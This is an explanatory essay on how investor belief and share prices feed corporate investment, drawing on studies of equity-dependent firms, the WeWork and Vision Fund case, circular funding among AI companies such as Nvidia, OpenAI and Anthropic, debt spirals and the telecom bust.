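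A high share price can also reflect good opportunities, which would lead a firm to invest more even if the price itself had no effect. Baker and colleagues therefore looked at share returns over the next three years, since overpriced shares should do badly as investors discover their mistake. Heavy investment did tend to come before poor returns, and the link was stronger among the dependent firms. Good opportunities alone can't easily explain that, though three-year returns are a very noisy measure of how overpriced a share was.

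In the theory behind the study, an overpriced firm sells as many shares as it can, but builds only the factories it would have built at a fair price and keeps the rest of the money. A low price reduces investment, because a firm that relies on selling shares to fund its projects will give up good ones rather than sell too cheaply. A higher valuation therefore increases investment only until the firm can pay for its good projects without underselling its shares.

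In *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005) also expect overpriced firms to invest too much. In their model, as in Harrison and Kreps's, shares become overpriced when investors disagree and pessimists can't sell short. They measured disagreement by the spread of stock analysts' profit forecasts for listed firms from 1986 to 2000. When the spread widened, firms sold more shares and invested more.

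But changes in disagreement accounted for about 6% of the variation in share sales and only 1.4% of the variation in investment. The firm's sales relative to its capital, a rough guide to what a new machine would earn, accounted for 48%. This may be partly because selling shares lowers a firm's share price, so the firm stops selling well before the overpricing has gone. In one example from Gilchrist and colleagues, a firm whose shares are 40% too expensive sells 14% of itself. A new machine then needs to earn 14.2% of its cost each year to be worthwhile, instead of 20%. If the firm sells only 7%, the machine has to earn 17%. They also point out that Amazon and Yahoo sold surprisingly few shares during the dot-com boom, despite their enormous valuations.

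The 1.4% estimate is probably too low. The method removes any effect that lifts all firms at once, as a general boom does, and analysts are likely to disagree less than most investors because they are better informed. But analysts may disagree more about a firm when its opportunities are changing. Gilchrist and colleagues estimate that improved opportunities could explain between a third and a half of the rise in investment.

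Campello and Graham (2013), in *Do stock prices influence corporate decisions?*, studied manufacturers with no technology business, whose shares rose with everyone else's during the 1990s. Firms that had trouble raising money responded strongly to the part of their share price that fundamentals didn't explain. They invested more, sold shares and saved some of the proceeds. This is closer to an experiment, since enthusiasm for the internet had little to do with the prospects of a company that made pumps or furniture. It still falls short of one because cheaper computers may have made those factories more productive too, and anything the researchers failed to measure about a firm's prospects would look like enthusiasm.

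Managers may also respond to share prices when they don't need to raise money. *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2019) argues that managers treat competitors' share prices as information about their own firm's prospects, and can't tell which part of a price is noise. If so, enthusiasm for one firm can encourage its rivals to expand, which would partly offset the favourite's advantage.

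### Shares that funds are forced to sell

When clients withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares to pay them, even if it has no concerns about the firms whose shares it sells. Researchers have therefore treated the resulting price falls as close to random.

Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang applied the method to takeovers in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets: The Impact of Prices on Takeovers* (2012). In an ordinary comparison, firms with low valuations hardly seem more likely to be bought, because share prices rise as soon as traders suspect that a bid is coming. Using the forced sales to isolate the effect of price on takeovers, they found that a fall in valuation from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points. This is a very large effect, since the usual chance was 6%. It would mean that a high share price protects a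 firm's independence as well as paying for its growth.

Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, found a flaw in the way such studies usually measure selling pressure. In simplified form, they multiply the number of shares that funds had to sell by the price at the start of the quarter, then divide by the dollar value of all trading in the stock during the quarter. Suppose funds have to sell 1,000 shares that started the quarter at $20, and investors trade 10,000 shares altogether. If the price stays at $20, the pressure is $20,000 out of $200,000, or 10%. Now suppose the firm loses its biggest customer and the price drops at once to $10. The trading is then worth only $100,000, and the measured pressure doubles to 20%, although the funds sold the same number of shares.

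So the measure partly records the firm's own bad news, which it was supposed to exclude. Once Wardlaw corrected this error, withdrawals from funds lowered share prices very little. If the forced sales barely moved prices, we can't learn much from them about the effects of a price change, and much of the seven points may come from firms that were in real trouble.

Another problem is that a fund in need of cash can choose what to sell. Huang, Ringgenberg and Zhang (2020), in *The Information in Asset Fire Sales*, found that prices stay low for years after such sales and attributed this partly to differences in what investors know. A buyer can't tell whether the fund needed the money or knew something bad about the firm.

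Money flowing into funds gives more direct evidence of the loop. *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses* (Wang, 2025) found that after unexpected inflows, firms had higher share returns and sold more new shares. Part of the price rise was then justified, because the firms had used the opportunity to become more valuable. The estimated size of the effect depends on an elaborate model of how firms and investors react to one another. In that model, the flows misdirect less capital than earlier estimates suggested.

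### SoftBank's Vision Fund and WeWork

SoftBank's Vision Fund was the most expensive attempt before the AI boom to use capital to turn companies into winners. SoftBank and its founder, Masayoshi Son, launched it in 2017 with nearly $100 billion, more than all American venture firms invested that year. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund promised $45 billion of it and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion. The fund seldom invested less than $100 million at a time, and Son encouraged founders to expand faster than they had planned.

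WeWork leased office buildings long-term, fitted them out attractively, and rented desks and rooms to tenants who could often leave at short notice. Its founder, Adam Neumann, later recalled Son telling him he was not being crazy enough. SoftBank and the Vision Fund repeatedly agreed to invest in WeWork.

| Date | New commitment from SoftBank and the Vision Fund | Valuation of WeWork |
|---|---|---|
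| August 2017 | $4.4 billion, including $1.4 billion for its Asian businesses | about $20 billion |
| August and November 2018 | $4 billion | above $40 billion |
| January 2019 | $2 billion | $47 billion |
| October 2019 | $5 billion in loans, and up to $3 billion to buy other holders' shares | about $8 billion |

Some of this money bought shares from employees and earlier investors, so WeWork never received it. It still had far more to spend than any competitor. By late 2018 it rented more office space in Manhattan than any other private tenant.

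In August 2019 WeWork published a prospectus for an IPO, and outsiders could see what the money had bought.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $436 million | $886 million | $1.82 billion |
| Loss | $430 million | $933 million | $1.93 billion |

WeWork's revenue and losses had both doubled each year, so after growing fourfold it still lost about a dollar for every dollar it took in. It had few economies of scale, because each new customer needed another desk, and a building in Chicago did not make a building in London cheaper. Its older competitor IWG, which owns Regus, had higher revenue, made a profit, and was worth around $4 billion on the stock market.

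Investors refused to pay anything close to $47 billion. Within weeks, WeWork's advisers were discussing valuations nearer $10 billion, Neumann had resigned as chief executive, and the company had withdrawn the IPO. WeWork also lost a $6 billion bank loan that depended on the share sale. It was close to running out of cash when SoftBank rescued it. All of this happened before the pandemic emptied its offices. WeWork eventually reached the stock market in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, at a valuation of about $9 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, and by most estimates SoftBank had lost about $14 billion on it.

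The fund had other failures besides WeWork. Katerra, which planned to cut construction costs by doing more of the work in factories, took about $2 billion from SoftBank and went bankrupt in 2021. Zume, which used robots to help make pizzas, received $375 million and gave up on pizza in early 2020. But the fund's $680 million stake in the food-delivery company DoorDash was worth about $11 billion after DoorDash's IPO in December 2020. The Vision Fund also owned a large part of Uber, whose delivery business was one of DoorDash's main competitors, so two of its investments were competing with each other. SoftBank made very large profits from the Vision Fund and its successor in the year to March 2021, but two years later the funds reported a record annual loss of about $32 billion.

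We can't know from this how WeWork would have done with less money. It might have failed years earlier, or it might have stayed smaller and made a modest profit, as IWG did. We also can't estimate an average effect from a few famous cases, because people remember the disasters. But these cases do disprove the simple version of kingmaking, in which enough capital makes any firm a winner. SoftBank's money gave WeWork size, publicity and a lead over its rivals, and kept it operating for several years, but couldn't make the business profitable.

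### From small firms to very large ones

Money and attention seem to help most when a firm has almost none. The first $50 on Kickstarter did more than the next $150, and firms short of cash responded to their share prices almost three times as strongly as other firms. Past that point, the measured effects are modest, at less than half an IPO over fifty investments or a few cents of spending for each dollar of market value. It is also uncertain how long the effects last. The venture firms kept their advantage for about a decade, but the studies of share prices mostly cover only a few years.

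Baker and colleagues' estimate of 3.3 cents of extra spending per dollar of added market value may not hold for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. If it did, a $300 billion rise in valuation would lead to about $10 billion of extra spending in the following year, which is a lot even for a frontier AI company. But the estimate comes from firms that tended to be young, indebted and short of cash, and Baker and colleagues found that investment responds less strongly as market value rises relative to a firm's assets. A private company also raises money directly from investors, often in a few huge rounds, so its spending could respond much more than the estimate implies, or hardly at all if the last round already paid for everything it could build.

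A company's dependence on outside investors matters more here than its size. A company that pays for its own growth, as Google does, resembles the least dependent fifth of companies in Baker and colleagues' sample. One that spends more than it earns still needs investors to believe in it, as WeWork did in September 2019. For such a company, the effect of investors' belief could be far larger than any of these averages. But there are too few companies of that size to test this statistically, and no one can run an experiment that gives $50 billion to a randomly chosen half of them.

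The studies also measured steps toward winning, such as attracting a donor, reaching an IPO, building a factory or avoiding a takeover. None tested whether the firm with more backing later took the market from an equally good rival. There is reasonably good evidence that belief in a firm brings it money and that the money increases its spending, at least if the firm needs it. Whether that spending then wins customers depends on the business. WeWork, for example, spent more than $10 billion and still failed.

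## Money flowing to the leading AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have since attracted far more money than WeWork did, and the loop that may connect this money to their success has more steps. Investors fund a company they expect to win. The company buys compute, which helps it build better models. Better models bring in revenue, which raises investors' expectations further. When Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, announced its results in November 2025, its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, spoke of "the virtuous cycle of AI". The evidence is good for some of these steps and limited for others.

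### From expectation to revenue

High expectations clearly bring in money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Existing shareholders sold 24 million of these shares and Anthropic sold the rest, so it received about $79 billion before costs for roughly 5% of the company. In September 2025, when investors valued it at $183 billion, it would have had to sell about 30% of the company to raise as much.

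The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, the Associated Press reported in Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The rise from the $83 offer price gave investors who bought at that price a gain of almost $14 billion on paper, but brought Anthropic no money. Anthropic could have raised most of that amount by selling the shares at $97.17.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic had signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The share sale raised about enough to cover that first year. Nvidia, a supplier in such deals, sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier.

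But a company can't turn money into compute immediately. Data centres take years to build, and some of the largest contracts don't begin until 2027 or later. Suppliers also keep part of the money as profit. Nvidia spends about $25 to make products it sells for $100. While chips are scarce, some of investors' extra money probably keeps that price high instead of buying more chips.

Compute does improve models, with diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his co-authors measured how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as developers use more compute to train it:

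loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and 100 times reduces it by about 21%. Researchers have since found the same pattern many times, though with different exponents. The formula doesn't show what an 11% lower loss is worth to a customer. It also doesn't explain why one company's models are better than another's, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used, and better methods can make up for less compute.

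The step from better models to revenue is the hardest to measure. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its models got much better over that year, but publicity, new products and a larger sales force also increased its revenue. To isolate the effect of better models, researchers would need to know how many customers would have paid for the old ones.

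Revenue affects expectations. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. Its valuation tripled from $61.5 billion in its March funding round to $183 billion in its September round. Expectations can also change without news about revenue, as they did on the first day of trading, when the company's valuation fell by about $260 billion between the opening and the close.

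### When AI firms fund one another

Much of the money in this loop comes from companies that are part of it. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, which ran its models on Microsoft's cloud service, and Amazon made a similar deal with Anthropic. These are circular investments, in which a supplier funds a customer that buys the supplier's products.

A study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that 55.2% of the investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms (Zhang, 2026, *Circular relationships among AI firms*). The study covers 1,246 AI firms and 972 investment relationships, according to *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an article on the Korean site PRISM AGENDA.

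An investment by one AI firm in another is not necessarily circular, because the two may have no other business together. Zhang's bulletin also reports how many of these investments overlap with a supply relationship, in which one of the firms sells to the other. The overlapping investments made up 16.1% of the number but 46.4% of the total value, so on average they were about four and a half times as large as those without a supply relationship. If the 55.2% is also a share of value, about a quarter of all the money invested in AI firms came from their suppliers or customers.

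Only 28.7% of what AI firms invested, by value, went to other AI firms, so they aren't just passing the same money around among themselves. If both percentages measure value, AI firms as a group invested nearly twice as much as they received, and must have earned or borrowed the difference. The results depend on which companies count as AI firms. If Microsoft counts as one, its investment in OpenAI is treated as AI money, even though much of it originally came from people buying office software.

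Suppliers have good reasons to fund customers. Car makers have long lent people the money to buy their cars. Fast Company Middle East points out that such deals give a chip maker long-term demand and an AI company a reliable supply of chips. Gary Tan argued in a DW interview that these ties encourage the companies to work toward the same goal, which helps a new technology spread faster. A supplier may also judge a customer better than a bank can, because it sees the customer's orders and knows how heavily the customer uses its chips.

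The arrangement can also be cheap for the supplier. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in an AI company, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $25 million to make. The chip maker gets its $100 million back and keeps its shares in the AI company. If the AI company fails and the shares become worthless, the chip maker loses only the $25 million it spent making the chips.

That is true only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $100 million in cash for them, the chip maker has given up $100 million for the shares it received, like any other investor. Circular investment therefore costs the chip maker least when demand is weak, which is also when it is most likely to mislead people who judge a supplier by its sales.

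Outsiders often can't tell which situation they are looking at. In a report summarised by Quartz (2026), the BIS criticises companies for disclosing the terms of these deals poorly.

### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use, according to a list of deals by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). Huang had recently estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre contains about $35 billion of Nvidia's products. If Nvidia invested $10 billion for each gigawatt, it would be funding somewhat less than a third of its own sales to OpenAI.

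Nvidia had not signed a final agreement for the $100 billion, though many news reports treated it as settled. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance" that it would sign one, according to Wccftech. Colette Kress, its finance chief, confirmed in December that the plan was still only a letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025). On 1 February 2026, Huang said of the $100 billion, "It was never a commitment", in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026). The day before, he had told reporters that Nvidia would join OpenAI's latest funding round, and that this might be Nvidia's largest investment ever.

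Nvidia bought shares in OpenAI. According to its quarterly report, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in all companies between late January and late July 2026, so it paid at most that much for OpenAI shares in those six months.

In August 2026 Nvidia signed a binding agreement to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent and power payments for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy, an affiliate of SoftBank, is building the campus, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease space there for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia had been considering $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

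Nvidia pays under this guarantee only if OpenAI fails to pay. SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready between early 2028 and early 2029. The guarantee for each phase begins when its lease does and shrinks over the lease's 20-year term. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with a few exceptions.

A guarantee like this makes it cheaper to build for a tenant that lenders don't fully trust. Suppose a developer needs to borrow $10 billion, and lenders want 9% interest if only the tenant promises to pay the rent, but 6% if Nvidia guarantees it too. The guarantee then saves the developer $300 million a year in interest without Nvidia having spent anything.

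The exchange could benefit Nvidia even if OpenAI gets into trouble. At $35 billion a gigawatt, 4.25 gigawatts would bring in about $150 billion of sales. After production costs, Nvidia would keep roughly $110 billion, slightly more than the most it could owe. However, prices may be lower by 2029, and a failing OpenAI would probably stop ordering chips before it stopped paying rent.

The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia is therefore backing OpenAI with its own credit until others are willing to lend to OpenAI without that backing. If the new data centres help OpenAI earn the rating, Nvidia's confidence in OpenAI will have helped make OpenAI creditworthy.

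SoftBank is part of the same circle. According to Lee, it sent OpenAI $10 billion on 1 October 2026 that it had borrowed in September. OpenAI pays rent to SoftBank's affiliate, and Nvidia guarantees that rent. OpenAI also buys chips from Nvidia, and both Nvidia and SoftBank own part of OpenAI.

Nvidia also supports AI clouds, which are smaller companies that buy its chips and rent them out. It promises to rent any capacity they can't rent to other customers.

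| Form of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | $42.4 billion in six months | At once |
| Promising to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | From 2027, if nobody else rents it |
| Guaranteeing data-centre leases | Up to $108.5 billion | If the tenant defaults |

A year earlier Nvidia had spent only $1.2 billion on shares in six months. It can afford the increase, since it made $117 billion in operating profit in the first half of its 2027 financial year. In Fortune (2026), Kress called the risk limited, partly because Nvidia could sell the equipment to others if a partner's plans changed. Selling it would be harder if several partners changed their plans at once.

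These investments also affect Nvidia's reported profit. Its pre-tax profit of $141 billion for those six months included $23.7 billion of gains on shares it owned. When investors become more optimistic about AI companies, Nvidia's holdings gain value, which raises its reported profit. An investor who takes that profit as independent evidence of a healthy AI industry is making the mistake that Soros found in the banks that lent to Brazil.

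### Oracle and AMD

Two other suppliers gained a lot of market value from deals with OpenAI in 2025. Oracle, a software and cloud company, agreed to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of compute over five years, beginning in 2027. After Oracle announced its new contracts in September, its shares rose by as much as 43% in a day and closed about 36% higher. Neuberger Berman's *The AI Story Isn't Going in Circles* puts the increase in Oracle's market value at $234 billion.

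That is a lot for one contract. Even at a 30% profit margin, $300 billion of sales would earn Oracle $90 billion over several years. Investors must have expected many more such contracts. They also had to assume that OpenAI could pay about $60 billion a year, when its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. Oracle's valuation had come to depend on whether other investors would keep funding OpenAI.

By mid-December Oracle's shares had fallen below their pre-announcement price. Oracle still had to build the data centres, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shares and securities that convert into shares. By then the share price was about half its September close, so Oracle had to issue roughly twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

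In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. To win OpenAI as a customer, AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, as AllMind reported. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises, with the last instalment available only if the price reaches $600.

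AMD's shares closed about 24% higher on the day of the announcement, at just over $200. The 160 million shares would have been worth about $32 billion at that price, but AMD's market value had risen by roughly $60 billion, so on paper AMD's other shareholders could give OpenAI all those shares and still be better off. Semafor's *Circular investment deals by major AI companies spark 'bubble' fears* (2025) noted that the deal had raised the value of what AMD was offering. OpenAI was receiving a large discount on its chips, funded by the rise in AMD's share price as investors welcomed OpenAI as a customer.

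At the end of 2025, AMD's shares were still about 30% above their price before the deal. They may have held up better than Oracle's partly because Oracle had to spend heavily before OpenAI paid it anything, whereas AMD could manufacture chips as OpenAI ordered them. But both share prices moved with the rest of the market and with news about other customers, so the difference is only weak evidence about the two deals.

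### The change of leader

For most of this period, investors treated OpenAI as the likely winner. In August 2026, Nvidia's results quoted Huang as saying that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, 2.7 times Anthropic's valuation the month before. Being the expected winner was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May 2026, and Anthropic was the first of the two to list on a stock exchange. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027.

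The model of belief and capital gives a rough idea of what Anthropic would have needed to recover. If the ratio of valuations in autumn 2025 was also the odds that investors gave each company, Anthropic had a 27% chance of winning. With *a* = 2, where capital is strong enough to create a tipping point, Anthropic could have recovered only if it was good enough to win 73% of the time with equal funds. With *a* = 0.8, any advantage in quality would eventually have been enough, and an advantage of 1.2 would have put Anthropic ahead after four rounds of funding.

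A valuation depends on how large and profitable investors expect a company to be, as well as on how likely they think it is to win. Even so, the change of leader is hard to reconcile with a very high *a*, unless Anthropic was far better than OpenAI. This supports the earlier estimate that *a* is not far above 1 among companies that can already afford to train frontier models.

Anthropic was well funded, though. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 alone, and Amazon and Google had backed it for years. Its example showed that a well-funded firm can overtake one with more capital, but not that a firm can win without capital.

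Suppliers helped keep the competition open by investing in rival AI companies. DW reports that Microsoft and Nvidia, both important partners of OpenAI, also invested heavily in Anthropic, which agreed to buy more cloud capacity and chips from them. A chip maker would prefer several rich customers bidding for its chips, because a single winner could demand lower prices or design its own. When investors questioned Nvidia's stakes in AI companies in 2025, Huang answered, "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI", according to Fortune (2025). Circular investment of this kind makes the whole industry more dependent on investors' confidence, but it may also make any one company's lead less secure.

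The order of events suggests that capital mostly followed results. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in the first eight months of 2025, before it raised the $13 billion in September, so the new money can't have caused that growth. But investors who backed the company when it had little revenue had paid to develop the models it was selling in those months. Each funding round partly rewarded past results and partly paid for the next ones. Researchers can't separate the two effects, because no leading AI company has gained or lost a lot of money for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

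More recent figures don't show clearly which company is ahead. Fortune, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Many outlets had given the figure as $70 billion in September, but Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model and the cloud company passes $70 to the model's developer, one developer might report $70 of revenue and another $100 for the same sale. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's figure would therefore make OpenAI look smaller than it is.

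Anthropic's valuation has been unstable too. Its shares fell below $83 within a week of listing but were about 45% above that price by 4 December, Fortune reported. That implies a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion. The company's prospects probably didn't change that much in two weeks. If the price holds, Anthropic will be able to raise money even more cheaply than it did in November, and it will have the advantage that OpenAI had in 2025.

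### Who pays for the growth

AI companies get money from both investors and customers, and optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about how much comes from each. The split matters because a boom can continue after investors stop paying only if customers fund it.

Optimists can point to customers who are spending their own money. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, far faster than WeWork's ever grew. Most of Nvidia's data-centre sales also go to companies that could pay for their chips without venture investors. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Google have profitable businesses outside AI. Kress expects AI labs themselves to account for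 only about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year.

Nvidia's investments could not have funded most of its sales, either. Its revenue in the six months to July 2026 was $178 billion. Even if all of the $42.4 billion it spent on shares had come back as orders, that would account for 24% of its revenue. The real proportion was probably lower, because the companies it invested in also spend investors' money on salaries, electricity and other suppliers' equipment. Nvidia's guarantees and promises to rent capacity may have led to further orders, but their largest effects will come later.

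The sceptics can reply that customers cover only part of the labs' costs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when its revenue was $10 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar customers paid, so more than half of its spending had to come from investors, lenders or money it had raised earlier. WeWork lost about the same amount per dollar of revenue in 2018. Anthropic is also unprofitable under standard accounting rules, and Ortutay writes that it would probably run through its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more.

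A lab has the economies of scale that WeWork lacked, so the comparison with WeWork is not entirely fair. If OpenAI stopped developing new models, its costs would fall sharply. But competitors would catch up within a year or so, and OpenAI would then lose the customers who want the best model and have to cut its prices for the rest.

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers also depend on the labs more than the figures show, because hyperscalers buy many of their chips to rent to labs. Some of the $900 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend will reach Nvidia this way, and Nvidia will count it as sales to hyperscalers. If the labs could no longer pay, the hyperscalers would have less reason to order chips, even though they could still afford them. Some of the labs' own customers are startups that pay with venture capital, so some of the labs' revenue also depends on investors.

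The revenue figures don't fit the claim that AI companies are only passing investors' money back and forth, but customers don't yet pay enough to support the current rate of building. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect firms to fund this building less with their own cash and more with debt, so it will increasingly depend on lenders sharing investors' confidence.

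## How the loop stops and what it leaves behind

Investors can lose confidence in a company while its technology is still improving. Its results may fall short of what they paid for, as WeWork's did, or a rival may look better. Early shareholders may become free to sell, a loan may fall due when lenders are nervous, or the share price may sink so low that selling new shares no longer helps. What happens next depends largely on how the company raised its money, because lenders can demand repayment and shareholders can't.

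### Disappointments, rivals and released shares

Investors are easier to disappoint when the share price is high. Suppose a company earns $2 a share, and investors pay $100 because they expect $3 next year. It earns $2.60. They now expect slower growth and pay 30 times earnings instead of 50, or $78. The share price has fallen 22% even though earnings rose 30%. If the company still needs outside money, each new share it sells raises 22% less for compute, which makes the next disappointment more likely.

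A rival can have this effect before it takes any customers. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model much cheaper than the best American ones, and said it outperformed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The sell-off that followed hit chip makers hardest, according to Ma's *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (2026). Investors feared that American AI companies would earn less and buy fewer chips. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record that month, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026), as traders considered how cheap models might affect profits from renting out compute. Anthropic still raised $79 billion four months later.

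Shareholders can also cause a fall by selling when they are first allowed to. Before a company lists, its staff and early backers usually agree not to sell for up to six months. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001) studied 1,948 such agreements and found that shares did about 1.5% worse than the market in the three days around the release, although everyone knew the date in advance. Facebook's shares fell by 6% when the first restrictions ended in August 2012, but rose by more than 12% that November, when a much larger block became free. The effect is usually small, but Anthropic may be more exposed than most companies because its offering covered only about 5% of its shares. If the owners of a tenth of the rest sold, the number of shares on the market would almost triple.

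### When new shares stop helping

Companies that hold bitcoin show most clearly how selling shares can stop working as a way to raise money, because a bitcoin is worth the same whoever owns it. The best known is Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a software company that began buying bitcoin in 2020 and paid for most of it by selling shares and borrowing.

Suppose such a company has 10 million shares and $100 million of bitcoin, or $10 a share. It sells enough new shares to buy another $100 million of bitcoin.

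| Price of the new shares | New shares sold | Bitcoin per share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 million | $13.33 |
| $12 | 8.3 million | $10.91 |
| $10 | 10 million | $10.00 |
| $8 | 12.5 million | $8.89 |

Investors pay more than $10 a share partly because they expect the bitcoin behind each share to keep growing, and it grows because they pay more than $10. Once the premium disappears, that growth stops. At $8 a share, the company does better to reverse the loop by selling bitcoin to buy back its own shares, and it shrinks.

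In late 2024 Strategy's market value was about three times that of its bitcoin. In July 2025 the company said that, with a few exceptions, it would not sell ordinary shares for less than 2.5 times the value of the bitcoin behind them, but it loosened that rule within weeks. Bitcoin then fell by about 30% between early October and the end of the year, and Strategy's premium over the value of its bitcoin almost vanished. In December Strategy set aside $1.44 billion from share sales to pay interest and dividends, so some of its new shareholders' money was going to earlier investors instead of into bitcoin. By February 2026 bitcoin was trading below Strategy's average purchase price of about $76,000.

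Strategy had no large debt to repay soon, so it could wait for a recovery. Sequans, a French chip designer that had also bought bitcoin, was less able to wait, and in November 2025 it sold 970 bitcoins to repay half of its convertible debt.

An AI company is better placed than either because it can benefit from selling shares even at a fair price, if it turns each dollar it raises into more than a dollar of value.

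### Why debt speeds up the fall

Suppose an AI cloud company owns $100 million of chips and has borrowed $70 million against them. The lender caps the loan at 70% of the chips' value and can demand repayment of anything above that. Then a faster chip comes out, and the old ones lose 10% of their value. The company has no spare cash, so it has to sell chips to repay the excess.

| | Value of chips | Loan | Loan as share of value |
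|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $70 million | 70% |
| Chip prices fall by 10% | $90 million | $70 million | 78% |
| The company sells chips to repay $23.3 million | $66.7 million | $46.7 million | 70% |
| These sales push prices down another 10% | $60 million | $46.7 million | 78% |
| The company sells chips to repay $15.6 million | $44.4 million | $31.1 million | 70% |

Chip prices have fallen by 19% in all. The company has lost 45% of its chips, and its owners' stake has shrunk from $30 million to $13.3 million. Without the loan, the company would still have all its chips, and its owners' stake would have shrunk by 19%.

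The same arithmetic applies when prices rise. If the chips had gained 10%, the company could have borrowed another $23.3 million and bought more. The lender sets the deadline when prices fall, but in this case the company could have taken its time. The lender might also have refused, and the new chips would have taken months to arrive.

A lender with no right to early repayment has to wait until the loan falls due. Suppose the company borrowed its $70 million for three years and planned to repay it with a new loan. When the three years are up, the ageing chips are worth $50 million, and a new lender offers 70% of that, or $35 million. The company has to find the other $35 million itself, even if it has never missed a payment.

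### The telecommunications bust

The closest precedent for suppliers funding AI companies is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition, and hundreds of new companies raised money to lay fibre-optic cable and sell connections. Many executives and analysts repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean almost 2,000-fold growth over three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling roughly every year, which would mean eightfold growth over the same period. The boom fits Soros's account because it combined a real trend, growing traffic, with a misconception about how fast traffic was growing.

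Lucent and Nortel made equipment for these networks and competed for orders partly by lending customers the money to buy it. By September 2000 Lucent had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, nearly a quarter of its annual revenue, though customers had drawn only part of it. Lucent could often report a sale when it shipped the equipment, long before it knew whether the customer could repay the loan.

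One of these customers was Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. Lucent also had to cut its reported revenue for 2000 by $679 million.

After technology shares peaked in March 2000, the new network companies found it harder and harder to sell shares or bonds. They stopped ordering equipment, and many stopped repaying their loans. In spring 2001 Lucent refused to lend Winstar any more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy owing Lucent more than $700 million. The telephone company IDT bought most of Winstar's business that December for about $42 million.

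An equipment maker that had lent to its customers thus lost its sales and its loans at the same time. Lucent's revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to $12 billion in 2002, partly because it had spun off some divisions, and its shares fell from more than $80 to less than $1. Nortel had bought other companies with its own expensive shares, much as the conglomerates did. It lost $19 billion in one quarter of 2001, mostly from writing down the value of those companies to far less than it had paid.

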